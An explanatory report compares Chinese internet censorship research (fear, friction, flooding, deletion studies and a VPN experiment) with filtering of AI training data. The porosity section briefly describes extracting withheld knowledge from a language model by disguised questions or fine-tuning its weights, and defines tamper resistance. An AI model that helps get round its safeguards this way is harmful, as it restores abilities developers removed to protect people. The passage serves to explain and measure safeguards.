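# Deletion, friction and flooding in Chinese internet censorship, compared with the filtering of AI training data

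## What are deletion, friction, flooding and fear, and what is a training-data filter?

Internet censorship in China is the use of laws, technical barriers and company practices by the Communist Party and the state to limit what people in the country can read and publish online. *Freedom on the Net 2026*, a survey by the American democracy organisation Freedom House, ranks China with Myanmar and Iran as the worst countries for internet freedom. Training-data filtering is a newer and much narrower practice. The developer of an AI language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, removes certain documents from the model's training text, usually so that the model learns less about a dangerous subject or picks up less abuse and junk.

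The terms fear, friction and flooding come from Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego.

### The parts of the Chinese system

The outermost part is the Great Firewall, which blocks selected foreign websites for anyone connecting from a Chinese internet address. Its equipment monitors traffic crossing the border and, among other methods, returns false addresses for blocked sites or cuts connections to them. Users can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which carries their traffic through an encrypted connection to a server abroad. Some barriers are only partial. *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, Roberts's doctoral dissertation (2014), recounts that after Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010, the government blocked the company's unfiltered Hong Kong search site but only slowed its other services. Gmail still worked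 on the mainland for about a quarter of requests.

Inside China, private companies carry out the censorship. The Party's Propaganda Department and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, direct social media platforms on what to remove. The platforms hire the censors and risk fines if they do not comply, as Roberts explained in a 2020 interview with Chen, in *Molly Roberts on Censored*. When Roberts began her research, software flagged posts by keyword and a person then took them down. Platforms have since automated more of this. For example, an image sent on WeChat, the messaging app, may never arrive if its hash (a short digital fingerprint) matches an entry in a database of banned pictures. Roberts and her co-authors Gary King and Jennifer Pan found that censors are more likely to remove posts that could help people gather or organise than posts that only criticise.

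More than 60 special operations between 2021 and 2025 removed 828 million items of "illegal and undesirable information" and took action against 170 million accounts, according to an article by Zhuang Rongwen, a deputy head of the Propaganda Department, translated in *2026: PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (Cowhig, 2026). That is roughly 450,000 items a day. The total is a poor guide to how many political posts disappear, because Zhuang was boasting as well as reporting, and the category is broad enough to include much besides politics.

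The government also directs workers known as the Fifty Cent Party to write social media posts under pseudonyms. Roberts (2017) estimated in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that they write hundreds of millions of posts a year, most of them cheerleading. Newspapers receive instructions too, and coordinate their articles during major political meetings and other sensitive periods.

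The state also punishes people for what they post. Chinese speech laws are vague enough to catch almost anyone. They forbid, for instance, information that "spreads rumors or disturbs social order". Under a rule that Roberts describes in the dissertation, a blogger can go to prison for up to three years if enough people view or share an illegal post. The authorities once detained a middle-school pupil who had accused the police in Gansu province of complicity in a death at a karaoke bar, but such cases were rare. Roberts wrote in 2017 that the state aimed its threats at journalists, activists, academics, entertainers and people with large online followings, and mostly left ordinary users alone. A recent case fits this pattern. In October 2026 the Taiwanese television host Kevin Tsai attended a campaign event for a candidate of Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party. His account on Weibo, a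 Chinese service similar to Twitter, then lost all its posts and its 36 million followers, according to a news agency report relayed by Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026).

Ordinary users now seem to have more to worry about. China Digital Times' *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026), a weekly digest from a site that archives censored Chinese material, examined tender documents for monitoring systems. The buyers wanted to tie traffic to named individuals, build profiles of them, see through encryption, keep evidence and punish violations. The digest concluded that VPN control seems to be moving from blocking towards investigating and catching users. IANS's *Internet censorship deepens in China as universities tighten surveillance of students* (2026) suggests a similar shift. Tender documents show what buyers want, but it is much less clear how well the systems work or how many people they lead to punishment.

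### Roberts's three mechanisms

Roberts (2018) argues in *Censored* that censorship may be enormously effective even when people can easily get round it. To explain how, she sorts methods of censorship by what they do to the people subject to them.

Fear deters people from speaking or reading by threatening punishment. It works only if people have some idea of what the rules forbid and what will happen if they break them. That makes it an awkward tool for a government. The rules draw attention to the subjects officials want to hide and make people resentful, and people who are too frightened to complain stop telling the state about its failures.

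Friction raises the time, money or effort needed to reach information without making it unreachable. Roberts likens it to a tax. Someone who wants to read a blocked site has to find a VPN, often pay for it, and put up with a slower connection. Friction works even when people don't notice the censorship. A censor or a bad connection might be stopping a page from loading, and most people just read something else.

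Flooding adds large amounts of other text so that people overlook the unwanted information or lack the patience to sort it from the rest. According to a reader's summary of *Censored* that Roberts reviewed in draft, friction makes the unwanted information harder to get, while flooding makes the alternatives easier to get. The added posts need not defend the government, and some are simply irrelevant.

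The idea began in a slightly different form in Roberts's dissertation, which placed information on two scales, one for how accessible it is and one for how far somebody has already collected the scattered facts into a usable whole. Friction pushes information towards the inaccessible end of the first scale and the scattered end of the second. For example, police who hold years of crash records can publish a clear table, or they can leave a reporter who wants to write about road safety to deal with forms, fees and a long wait. If her deadline is a few days off, she may well drop the story.

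In this first version, flooding works in the opposite direction, mostly by promoting a message. Her example is a local government that wanted public support for a controversial chemical plant. It found studies that played down the environmental damage, offered them to newspapers, and hired sympathetic experts to post in online forums. The later work puts more emphasis on distraction.

Roberts also explained when friction and flooding should fail. Both depend on the censor's control of the information, and that control weakens if other people can gather the same facts or if a rival group has a reason to release them. Beijing's smog is her example of people gathering the facts themselves. The government published falsified pollution figures and used the Firewall to keep American measurements from Chinese readers, but residents could see the smog, and other organisations eventually began collecting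 their own data.

One part of the censorship system can work through more than one of the three mechanisms. When a platform deletes a post, potential readers face friction, and the author, who notices that the post is gone, may take the deletion as a warning. Threatening a blogger who has a million readers creates friction for all of them, because the posts never appear. So few people get past the Firewall that the state can more easily watch and threaten them. Researchers therefore have to measure how much each mechanism contributes, and Roberts's surveys and experiments suggest that inconvenience, far more than fear, keeps most ordinary users away from censored material.

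In her interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts counts deletion as a kind of friction, listing the removal of posts with slowed websites and rearranged search results. This makes sense for human readers, because censors rarely remove every post on a subject, and someone who cares enough can keep searching, ask a friend or install a VPN. This report still uses a separate name, targeted deletion, for removing chosen items and leaving the rest in place, because the item may be a training document instead of a post. During pretraining, a model processes the documents its developers supply and cannot search for those they removed, so whatever it learns about the subject has to come from the documents that remain.

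### How a language model is made

A language model learns from a corpus, a very large body of text. Most of the text typically comes from automated copies of the public web, with books, scientific papers and computer code added. For a large model, the corpus runs to trillions of words. Developers clean the corpus before training by removing duplicates, broken pages and spam. A training-data filter is a procedure that removes documents or passages before the model learns from them, usually at this same stage.

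The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of terms whose presence in a document triggers removal or a closer look. Blocklists take little compute but are imprecise. One that contained the name of the plague bacterium would catch a laboratory protocol, but also a hospital leaflet and many history books. A classifier, a small model that scores how likely a text is to belong to an unwanted category, takes more of the context into account. The developer picks a threshold and removes everything that scores above it. Developers can also use the two in sequence, running the slower classifier only on documents the blocklist has flagged.

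A training-data filter will miss some unwanted documents and remove some harmless ones. Suppose a corpus holds a billion documents, 100,000 of them on the unwanted subject, and a filter catches 99 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would leave 1,000 unwanted documents in place and remove about 10 million harmless ones. Lowering the threshold for flagging a document would leave fewer unwanted documents but remove more harmless ones.

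The next step is pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set at random. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then computes an error, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* approaches 0. The procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly, and repeats this across the whole corpus.

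A language model gains knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text, since weights that make "Paris" more likely after "The capital of France is" improve its predictions. The finished model can recite some often-repeated passages word for word, but it doesn't store documents separately, so a developer can't later take one out. Removing a document from the corpus after pretraining doesn't change the weights.

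Towards the end, many developers switch to a stage of training on selected data, known by names such as mid-training or annealing. This stage uses fewer and better texts (textbooks, mathematics, carefully chosen web pages), and the adjustments to the weights get smaller as it goes on. A developer may filter the data for either stage or both, so the statement that a model had "filtered data" is incomplete unless the reader knows which stages were filtered.

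Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, in this case example conversations. They then reinforce the kinds of answer that people or other models rate highly. Refusals, in which the model declines to answer a request, mostly come from this stage. A model may refuse to explain something that its weights would let it explain. Some companies also run separate classifiers that screen questions and answers without changing the model.

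Developers can add synthetic text, which is text written by a model, at any of these points. They mix it into the pretraining corpus where natural text on a subject is scarce, use it in the late stage as rewritten articles or worked exercises, and use it for the example conversations in post-training. Adding synthetic text changes the proportions of the training data without removing any existing text.

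### Porosity

Roberts calls Chinese censorship porous because there is a way around every part of it. More exactly, porosity is how easily a determined seeker can get past a restriction. Its two measures are the success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the information, and the amount of time, money, effort or computing power the seeker spends.

Google's slowed services show how the two connect. If one request in four gets through, and each try is independent of the last, a user needs four tries on average. In general, if each try succeeds with probability *p* and takes effort *c*, the expected effort of getting through is *c/p*. Anyone who persists will almost certainly read her e-mail, though the delay will irritate her. The formula does not hold when all the failures have one cause. If a censor has removed every copy of a document from a website, searching that site a hundred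 times will not find it.

Neither measure is the same as the number of people who get past the barrier. In a 2015 survey of urban residents that Roberts analysed, only 5 percent had ever got over the Firewall, but many of the others did not use the internet or did not know that the Firewall existed. According to Roberts's *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), a user needs awareness of the censorship, an incentive to seek the information, and the resources to get round the barrier. Porosity concerns how much of those resources a user will have to use if she already has the awareness and the incentive.

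With a language model, the seeker is someone trying to get withheld information out of it. The success rate is the share of questions, plain or disguised, that the model answers correctly. The effort may be hours spent rewording requests or further training, since anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model on new documents. Tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning a safeguard withstands before the removed ability returns. A model could fail all of a thousand plain questions on a filtered subject and still answer most of them after an afternoon's fine-tuning on a few hundred documents. Its porosity would then look like zero if measured only with plain questions, but very high if measured after fine-tuning.

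## What do Chinese censors delete, and what do they leave up?

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) proposed that Chinese censors target collective-action potential. Under this theory, censors remove posts about events that have brought people together outside the government's control, or might do so, whether the posts praise the government or attack it. They contrasted this with what they called the state critique theory, which holds that censors delete criticism of the government.

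The state critique theory predicts that censors will delete an angry complaint about a policy that nobody is protesting against and leave up praise for the government during a riot. The theory of collective-action potential predicts the reverse.

### Collecting posts before the censors read them

To compare deleted posts with surviving ones, King and colleagues had to save posts before the censors removed them. In the first half of 2011 their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, then returned to each address repeatedly to check whether the post was still there. The software was fast enough because the censors read posts mostly by hand. Deletions were easy to tell from broken links because sites put up notices that the page no longer existed or was under investigation, sometimes with pictures of Jingjing and Chacha, the internet police's cartoon characters. On three subjects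 that the researchers watched almost continuously, the vast majority of deletions came within 24 hours of posting, though a few came more than five days after.

The posts came from blogs and discussion forums, 59 percent of them from the blogging service of one large company, Sina. The researchers chose 85 topics and graded them in advance by political sensitivity. They rated the dissident artist Ai Weiwei high, the one-child policy medium and a popular online game low. Keyword searches on these topics produced about 3.7 million posts, and the researchers analyzed a random sample of 127,283 more closely.

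Censors removed about 13 percent of all posts. A topic's sensitivity was a poor predictor of removal. They removed 24 percent of posts on highly sensitive topics such as dissidents, 17 percent on moderately sensitive topics, and 16 percent on low-sensitivity topics such as video games. If censors were mainly targeting sensitive subjects, we would expect a gap of more than eight points between the high and low groups.

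The method could not detect posts that people were too cautious to write or that a keyword filter blocked before publication. King and colleagues thought these missing discussions were probably few, but likely to be the ones that mattered most to the government.

### Censorship magnitude

The number of online posts about a topic usually stays low and jumps when something happens. The researchers counted daily posts on each of 85 topics over six months and used a statistical test to find days with unusually high counts. The test picked almost the same days as a simpler rule that selects any day more than three standard deviations above the rest of the period. They found 87 bursts, spread over 67 of the topics.

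They then read the posts in each burst, identified the event that had prompted it, and assigned the event to one of five categories: collective-action potential, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy, and other news. Two people who knew Chinese politics independently repeated the sorting and agreed on 86 of the 87 events. They disagreed about an incident in which students threw shoes at Fang Binxing, the architect of the Great Firewall.

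An event had collective-action potential if it met any of three conditions:

- it involved a protest or an organised crowd outside the internet;
- it related to a person who had organised or incited collective action in the past;
- it related to nationalism of a kind that had led to protest before.

The researchers applied this test to events, not to individual posts. They suspected that the censors did the same, because two censors would often disagree about whether a given post might bring people onto the streets. Censors can agree much more easily on whether a post is about the riots in Zengcheng or the lychee harvest there.

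Their measure of the censors' extra effort, censorship magnitude, is a subtraction:

censorship magnitude = percentage of a topic's posts removed during a burst − percentage removed outside all bursts

After Ai Weiwei's arrest on 3 April 2011, censors removed 50 percent or more of the posts in the burst that followed, compared with 10 to 15 percent for most topics in ordinary times, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*, which reports a talk by King. The magnitude, which is the difference between the two rates, was therefore at least 35 percentage points. A footnote in the 2013 paper gives a lower ordinary rate of 3 to 5 percent, which would raise the magnitude to at least 45. Another burst followed speculation that the government might reverse the one-child policy. Many of those posts opposed the policy, but the removal rate hardly changed,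 so the magnitude was close to zero.

Censorship magnitude averaged 27 points for events with collective-action potential, −1 for policy events and −4 for other news. The negative numbers mean that censors removed a slightly smaller share of posts than usual during bursts of discussion. People could criticise almost any government programme except censorship. Censors removed a great deal of pornography and criticism of the censors throughout the six months, whether or not there was a burst.

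Some of the most heavily deleted discussions had little to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a false rumour that the iodine in salt protects against radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province. Censors deleted many posts about it, more on local websites than on national ones. On one local site, they also removed every post supporting Chen Fei, an environmental activist who had earlier founded a group with more than 400 registered members, although he had the central government's backing. The state critique theory, which holds that censors target criticism of the state, doesn't explain either case.

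### Did it matter which side a post took?

The category averages don't rule out that, within a burst about a protest, censors singled out posts that criticised the government. To check, the researchers had to estimate separately how often censors removed critical posts and supportive ones.

Native speakers of Chinese labelled a small sample of posts as critical of the state, supportive of it, or neither. A statistical program then used the labelled sample to estimate the share of each kind among the remaining posts, without having to classify any single post correctly. This gives the share of deleted posts that were critical. The researchers wanted the converse, the share of critical posts that censors deleted, and got it from Bayes' theorem:

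share of critical posts removed = *ar* / (*ar* + *b*(1 − *r*))

Here *r* is the share of all posts that censors removed, *a* is the share of removed posts that were critical, and *b* is the share of surviving posts that were critical. In a made-up example, censors removed 60 percent of the posts in a burst, and 30 percent of the removed posts and 10 percent of the surviving posts were critical. Censors therefore removed 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82 percent, of the critical posts.

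In the real data, King and colleagues first looked at three events that clearly met their definition: Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in Fuzhou by a man angry about the demolition of housing. Censors removed about 80 percent of both the critical and the supportive posts about these events. They removed about 10 percent of each kind of post about the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices. A random sample from all the bursts showed the same pattern. The 80 percent is higher than the figure for the whole Ai Weiwei burst, probably in part because a burst also includes posts that contain the right keywords but are about something else.

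Censors left up a post that called the city government of Yulin, in Shaanxi province, shameless and greedy, and claimed that its officials all had mistresses. They deleted another that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's compensation for demolished homes.

### The 2014 experiment

The 2013 study could only cover posts that had appeared online, even if briefly. Posts about protests may also differ from posts about food prices in who writes them, which words they contain and which websites they appear on, and any of these differences might attract a censor's attention.

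King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, dealt with both problems by writing the posts themselves. They opened two accounts on each of 100 social media sites, including the three largest Twitter-like services, and submitted 1,200 posts over three short periods between April and July 2013. Assistants wrote every post by hand, modelling it on real ones, and kept it to between 100 and 200 characters. Four of the events had collective-action potential:

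- the funeral of a Tibetan woman who had set herself on fire in protest, which drew demonstrators;
- a village revolt in Panxu, in Fujian province, over farmland that officials had taken for a golf course;
- the release of an album by Ai Weiwei about his imprisonment;
- a deadly clash between police and Uyghur protesters in Xinjiang.

They compared these with eight subjects that people were discussing widely but not protesting about, such as fines for driving through yellow lights and a proposed tax on rents.

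Each account submitted one post about a collective-action event and one about another subject, with one post supporting the government and the other criticising it. The experiment randomised which post was supportive, the order of the posts and the particular events. The same assistants wrote all four kinds of post and used the same keywords whether or not the event involved collective action.

Random assignment made the accounts and websites that received protest posts similar, on average, to those that received the others, so a difference in removal rates had to come from the posts. The researchers also knew about every post they had submitted, including those that never appeared. But they could not randomly assign features to the events. The Xinjiang clash was a protest, but it was also about ethnic policy and involved many deaths, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these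 features. The comparison of support with criticism is cleaner because both kinds of post were about the same event.

Writing about a collective-action event raised a post's chance of removal by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Taking the government's side made almost no difference. Its estimated effect was slightly above zero for six of the twelve events and slightly below zero for the other six, and all but one of the confidence intervals included zero.

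### What the filters and the software showed

The experiment also measured the keyword filters that the 2013 study had missed. Of the 100 sites, 66 automatically held at least some posts for review before publication. These sites held 40 percent of all the posts that King and colleagues submitted, and 63 percent of the held posts never appeared. The earlier method would therefore have missed about a quarter of the team's posts.

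This was not a serious flaw in the 2013 study, because the filters were bad at finding protest posts. Automatic review accounted for only 0.3 of a percentage point of the difference between protest posts and the rest, with a confidence interval that included zero. It held posts that supported the government slightly more often than posts that opposed it. The words that best distinguished held posts from the others included "masses", "terror", "Xinjiang", "go on the streets" and "corruption". Posts praising the new anti-corruption policy tended to use "corruption" more often than posts attacking it. Human censors then read the held posts and corrected many of the filters' mistakes.

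Government-run websites held back the most posts, and King and colleagues attribute this to the penalties for a mistake. An employee of a government site who lets through a post about a protest may lose her job immediately, while a private company wants to publish as much as it can to attract users.

King and colleagues set up their own discussion site in China to see how censorship works from the inside. They bought a web address, rented server space and installed one of the country's most popular forum programs. No one outside the team could use the site. By default, the program reviewed nothing automatically, but the site's owner could have it hold posts by keyword, user, internet address or forum, and could delete posts in bulk. Companies could therefore choose their own methods, and the researchers suggest that the government may have wanted them to compete at censorship. The software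 company's support staff readily explained how to keep such a site within the government's requirements, and recommended hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The researchers used that ratio to estimate that social media companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors, not counting government censors.

### Cases at the edge of the theory

King and colleagues also tested events that fell just outside their definition. One was the annual 1 July demonstration in Hong Kong, where the crowds gather outside the mainland. Another was an online-only protest in which people photographed themselves with copies of a women's rights activist's sign about a school principal under investigation for taking six girls to a hotel. Posts about these events did not disappear noticeably more often than posts about ordinary policy. Neither did posts about corruption, even when they named officials.

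For President Xi Jinping and a few notoriously sensitive subjects, the researchers went back to collecting other people's posts. They needed a burst of discussion about Xi unrelated to protest, and found one in December 2013. Xi had queued for steamed buns in a Beijing restaurant, and people used the visit to argue about house prices, poverty, propaganda and the absence of elections.

| Subject of the burst | Posts removed | 95% confidence interval |
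|---|---|---|
| Xi's visit, critical posts | 18% | 13–22% |
| Xi's visit, supportive posts | 14% | 8–22% |
| Xi's visit, posts that only described it | 21% | 18–24% |
| A woman's story of marrying for a view of Lhasa's Potala Palace | 12% | not given |
| Jokes about a Xinjiang office with a 54-character name | 10% | not given |
| Artists, Ai Weiwei among them, and their cats | 6% | not given |

King and colleagues took the first two rows as support for their theory, since censors removed critical posts about as often as supportive ones. But the intervals are wide enough that the true rates could differ by several points. Censors also deleted posts about Xi, whether critical or supportive, more often than posts in the other three bursts, so they may have been stricter about him as a subject. The last three bursts are weak tests because censors may treat a joke about a long name very differently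 from an argument for Uyghur independence. They show only that mentioning Tibet, Xinjiang or Ai Weiwei was not enough to get a post deleted.

### Why would a ruler leave criticism up?

The central government of a large country has trouble finding out what its local officials do, because corrupt and incompetent officials hide it. Suppose officials in 10 of 100 counties are stealing from farmers, and the central government can inspect only ten counties. If it picks them at random, it will find one of the corrupt counties on average. If farmers can complain online, inspectors can start with the counties that produce the most complaints, and should do much better.

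King and colleagues argue that China's leaders use severe complaints to identify officials to replace, and that replacing them makes the system look responsive. They think this probably does more to prevent unrest than slanting the news would. Their 2013 paper draws on earlier work with the same logic, including Peter Lorentzen's formal model of an authoritarian government that balances open media, which limit local corruption, against censorship, which protects its stability.

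The balance is necessary because citizens read the complaints as well as inspectors. A farmer who sees fifty complaints about the county chief learns that fifty other people are angry too, which could help him decide whether to organise a march. One way to handle this is to delete by event. Censors can leave complaints up while people are only complaining, then delete everything about the event, including praise, once a crowd has formed or seems likely to.

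The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The two studies recorded what censors removed, not whether complaints on blogs led to officials being dismissed, and the 2013 paper presents the idea as speculation. The explanation also fits some kinds of criticism better than others. Beijing can act on a complaint about a county chief, but from a demand for competitive elections it mostly learns that someone wants the leadership removed.

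### How well does the finding hold up?

In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) object that the government had asked for some of the criticism. Chinese authorities sometimes publish draft policies for public comment, and a significant portion of the posts in the 2013 sample coincided with such campaigns. Censors have little reason to delete criticism that the government has requested.

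Suppose, for illustration, that censors remove 5 percent of invited criticism, 15 percent of uninvited criticism and 10 percent of supportive posts. If half the criticism is invited, they remove 10 percent of criticism overall, the same share as for supportive posts. A researcher who doesn't separate the two kinds of criticism will conclude that criticizing makes no difference to whether a post is removed, although censors remove uninvited criticism more often than supportive posts. After reanalysing the published totals and studying censorship directives, Gueorguiev and Malesky concluded that the evidence supports only a more conservative version of the thesis.

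The objection matters most for policy events and is much weaker for protests. No ministry invited comments on the Fuzhou bombings, for example, and censors removed supportive posts about them as readily as critical ones. The objection still partly applies to the 2014 experiment. The team wrote its own critical posts, but they were about real policies. If the government was consulting the public on any of those policies, censors could have mistaken the planted posts for invited comments.

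Shao (2018), in *The Dilemma of Criticism*, argues that censors treat two kinds of criticism differently. A performance challenge complains about bad public services, such as pollution or poor schools. A political challenge questions the Communist Party's right to rule alone. The government can answer a performance challenge by doing a better job, but it has no comparable answer to a political one. Deleting complaints about performance would only suggest that officials had nothing to offer but a cover-up.

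Shao also found a weakness in the 2014 study's choice of protests. Three of the four events, those concerning Tibet, Xinjiang and Ai Weiwei, involved collective action but also challenged one-party rule. Only the village revolt in Panxu was mainly a quarrel with local officials. The censors may therefore have deleted some of the posts for their politics.

To separate the two explanations, Shao wrote 22 hypothetical news scenarios and varied key terms in them, such as an official's rank or the number of deaths. About 60 Chinese journalists and editors rated how politically sensitive each would be to publish, on a seven-point scale. Political challenges raised the ratings. Performance challenges did not raise them on their own, but did when combined with a strong political challenge. Journalists receive propaganda instructions at work, so they have a good idea of what is forbidden, but their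 ratings are only opinions about the news media, and the sample was small.

Shao accepts that the threat of collective action increases censorship whatever the nature of the criticism, and the results are consistent with this. Even in Panxu, the least political of the four cases, writing about the protest raised the chance of removal by around 20 percentage points or more. Censors also deleted posts about the 2011 salt panic, which challenged nobody's right to rule. The broader claim from 2014, that people can say whatever they like about the state and its leaders if no collective action is involved, is more doubtful. In the experiment, the "critical" posts about policy mostly opposed things like a rent tax. King and colleagues did find surviving posts that called for multi-party competition, but those posts don't show how many similar ones the censors had removed.

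Leaked instructions to the news media are consistent with Shao's survey. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, examined 1,403 secret directives from the propaganda authorities and found that over the years they banned fewer reports and guided more. Tai also concluded, in a passage that Shao quotes, that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Anonymous journalists leaked the directives, so the collection is not a random sample. Newspapers also differ from blogs, because an editor can obey an order before a story is published, while a platform mostly has to remove posts after they appear.

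The evidence so far suggests that censors delete posts about events with collective-action potential far more heavily than other posts, mostly leave up complaints about everyday government failures, and delete direct challenges to the Party's rule more often than the 2014 paper reported. The distinction between organising and criticising is clear enough that researchers have since tested whether Chinese chatbots' refusals follow it.

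It is less clear how well these findings describe Chinese social media in 2026. The main data come from 2011, before Xi took power, and from 2013, his first year as president. People then reviewed most posts by hand, and thousands of them could consistently apply the rule of judging a post by the event it discussed. Platforms have since automated more of the work, and software that can score each post individually makes such a rule less necessary.

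Kevin Tsai recently lost his Weibo account after attending a campaign event in Taiwan, which does not fit the 2013 theory well. The event took place outside the mainland, and in 2013 there was no clear increase in deletions of posts about a far larger gathering in Hong Kong. Shao's theory explains the case more easily, since Taiwan's competitive elections challenge one-party rule. But censors may well treat a celebrity more harshly than an ordinary user who writes the same thing.

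## Why does inconvenience work when people could get round it?

Roberts's comparison of friction to a tax can be written as a small cost model. Suppose an item is worth *v* minutes of someone's time. Reading it ordinarily costs her *c* minutes, and censorship adds *t* more. She looks for it only if

*v* > *c* + *t*

Without censorship, a person looks for an item if its value to her, *v*, is greater than the effort of finding it, *c*. Censorship adds extra effort, *t*, which stops the people whose *v* lies between *c* and *c* + *t*. People who value the item less would not have looked anyway, and people who value it more will make the extra effort and read it.

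How many people the tax stops depends on how *v* varies across the population. As an illustration, suppose it follows an exponential distribution, in which low values are common and high values increasingly rare, with a mean of *m* minutes. The share of people who value the item at more than *x* minutes is then e^(−*x*/*m*). Of those who would have looked without censorship, the share who still look is

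e^(−(*c*+*t*)/*m*) / e^(−*c*/*m*) = e^(−*t*/*m*)

If the extra time readers will spend to get an item follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 minutes, a 5-minute delay leaves e^(−2.5), or about 8 percent, of them. A 10-minute delay leaves 0.7 percent. But if the mean were 20 minutes, perhaps because the readers needed the item for their work, a 5-minute delay would leave 78 percent. These numbers are invented, and a real population may well contain more very keen readers than an exponential distribution allows, but a delay that a determined person would hardly notice can still stop nearly everyone who is only mildly curious.

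William Hobbs and Roberts roughly measured the real effect by comparing Twitter use in mainland China, where the Firewall had blocked the service since 2009, with use in Hong Kong, where it was open. They estimated that 0.026 percent of mainland internet users tweeted on a given day in 2014, against 1.7 percent in Hong Kong, about 65 times the mainland share. Some of that gap arises because Twitter is worth less to people whose friends are all on Chinese services such as Weibo. So *v* is best read as how much more a person values an item than whatever they would read instead.

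### Free access for students in Beijing

If inconvenience alone kept people from blocked sites, removing it should lead them to visit. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) tested this with university students in Beijing.

They recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in November 2015 and followed them for 18 months. They set aside 331 who already used a tool for getting past the Firewall, and randomly assigned the rest to four groups:

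| | No encouragement | Temporary encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| No free tool | 185 students | 328 students |
| Free tool for 18 months | 313 students | 650 students |

The tool was one of the best on the Chinese market and normally cost $25 a month. Students could set it up in less than a minute, and afterwards it ran by itself, so *t* was close to zero. The tool's server logged every visit to a foreign website under a participant number, and the students knew this.

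According to Chen and Yang's 2018 draft, 55 percent of the students who received only the tool activated it. Missed messages alone do not explain why the rest didn't, because 86 percent of the students who were given a subscription to Youku, a Chinese video service, in the same way and at the same time activated it within a week. Active users in the tool-only group spent 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, with Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter at the top of the list. They spent almost no time on foreign news sites, and fewer than 5 percent of them read any regularly.

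The logs didn't show what students read or watched on Twitter and YouTube, because traffic to those sites is encrypted. Some of it may have been political. The researchers found no relationship between how much time these students spent on foreign sites each week and how much sensitive news there was that week.

The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and explained that these often reported sensitive events differently from Chinese media. The newsletters had no visible effect on what students read. In the next two months, the researchers ran four quizzes and paid $2.50 for a correct answer to each. Students could find the answers within minutes on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Students who had activated the tool then increased their reading of the site to 5.6 minutes a week.

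The encouraged students kept reading after the quizzes stopped. Over the remaining year, students with both the tool and the encouragement spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than students with only the tool, even counting those who never activated it as zero. For comparison, paying subscribers in the United States averaged 12.9 minutes. The Chinese students also read more during major news events. Their reading was 157 percent above average in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, and 180 percent above average when Donald Trump spoke by telephone with Taiwan's president. When the free subscriptions ran out, about 23 percent of the encouraged students paid to renew. Nearly 21 percent of those who had received only the tool also intended to renew, although they hardly ever read foreign news, so search, social media and entertainment must account for part of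 the demand.

Chen and Yang argue that students had underestimated the value of foreign news to them. In the cost model, *v* has to be a guess, because people decide whether to look for an item before they read it. The researchers compare the situation to a slot machine with an unknown payout. A player who believes the machine pays badly never plays, and so never finds out that she is wrong. The quizzes in effect paid students to try foreign news a few times. Afterwards, students thought they could learn more from foreign outlets and were willing to pay about a third more for access. Habit may also have played a part, as Chen and Yang acknowledge, but habit alone would not necessarily have changed students' opinions of the outlets.

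The reading changed their political opinions too. On a scale of 0 to 10, encouraged students with the tool rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower than students who had not been exposed to foreign news. They also expected the Chinese economy to grow 0.9 percentage points more slowly. The share who planned to apply to foreign graduate schools was 13.5 percentage points higher than the 21.1 percent among other students. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford research brief, gives this as a 64 percent increase. They were no more likely to report taking part in protests. Not all their new beliefs were more accurate. For example, their forecasts for the Shanghai stock market were too pessimistic.

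Students who read foreign news passed little of it on. If a student actively read foreign news sites and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang combined this figure with the low demand in a simple model of the student population. They concluded that censorship would survive even if far more students had free access, because few would look and those few would tell hardly anyone. But if every student also received the encouragement, enough would start reading for the news to reach all the students.

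The participants were mostly students at one of China's top universities, so the exact numbers may not hold for other people. About a quarter dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in every group. The most robust result is probably that removing nearly all the friction was not enough to make most of these students read the news.

### How much of this is fear?

Chen and Yang think fear was unlikely to be the main reason students stayed away from foreign news. A payment of $2.50 got students reading, but it would hardly compensate anyone who expected trouble with the police. Among students using the logged tool, about 77 percent of the men and 62 percent of the women visited a pornographic site at least once.

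They also measured how much students hid their opinions in the surveys. They gave half the students five statements, including "I completely trust the central government of China", and asked only how many they agreed with. The other half did the same with just the four harmless statements, then answered the question about trust directly. Comparing the average counts shows what share of the first half distrusted the government without exposing any individual. That share was 69.7 percent, against 68.9 percent among students who answered directly. If fear had distorted the answers, we would expect a larger gap.

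But these students should have felt little fear. They had volunteered for a long study, the researchers had promised them anonymity, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated VPNs when the study began. At the lower-ranked university, however, the researchers came under severe political pressure and cut recruitment short.

In *Censored*, Roberts tests whether deletion frightens bloggers by comparing those who had written nearly identical posts, only some of which the censors deleted. The bloggers who lost posts kept writing about the forbidden subject and complained more about censorship. If deletion worked as a threat, they should have moved on to safer subjects.

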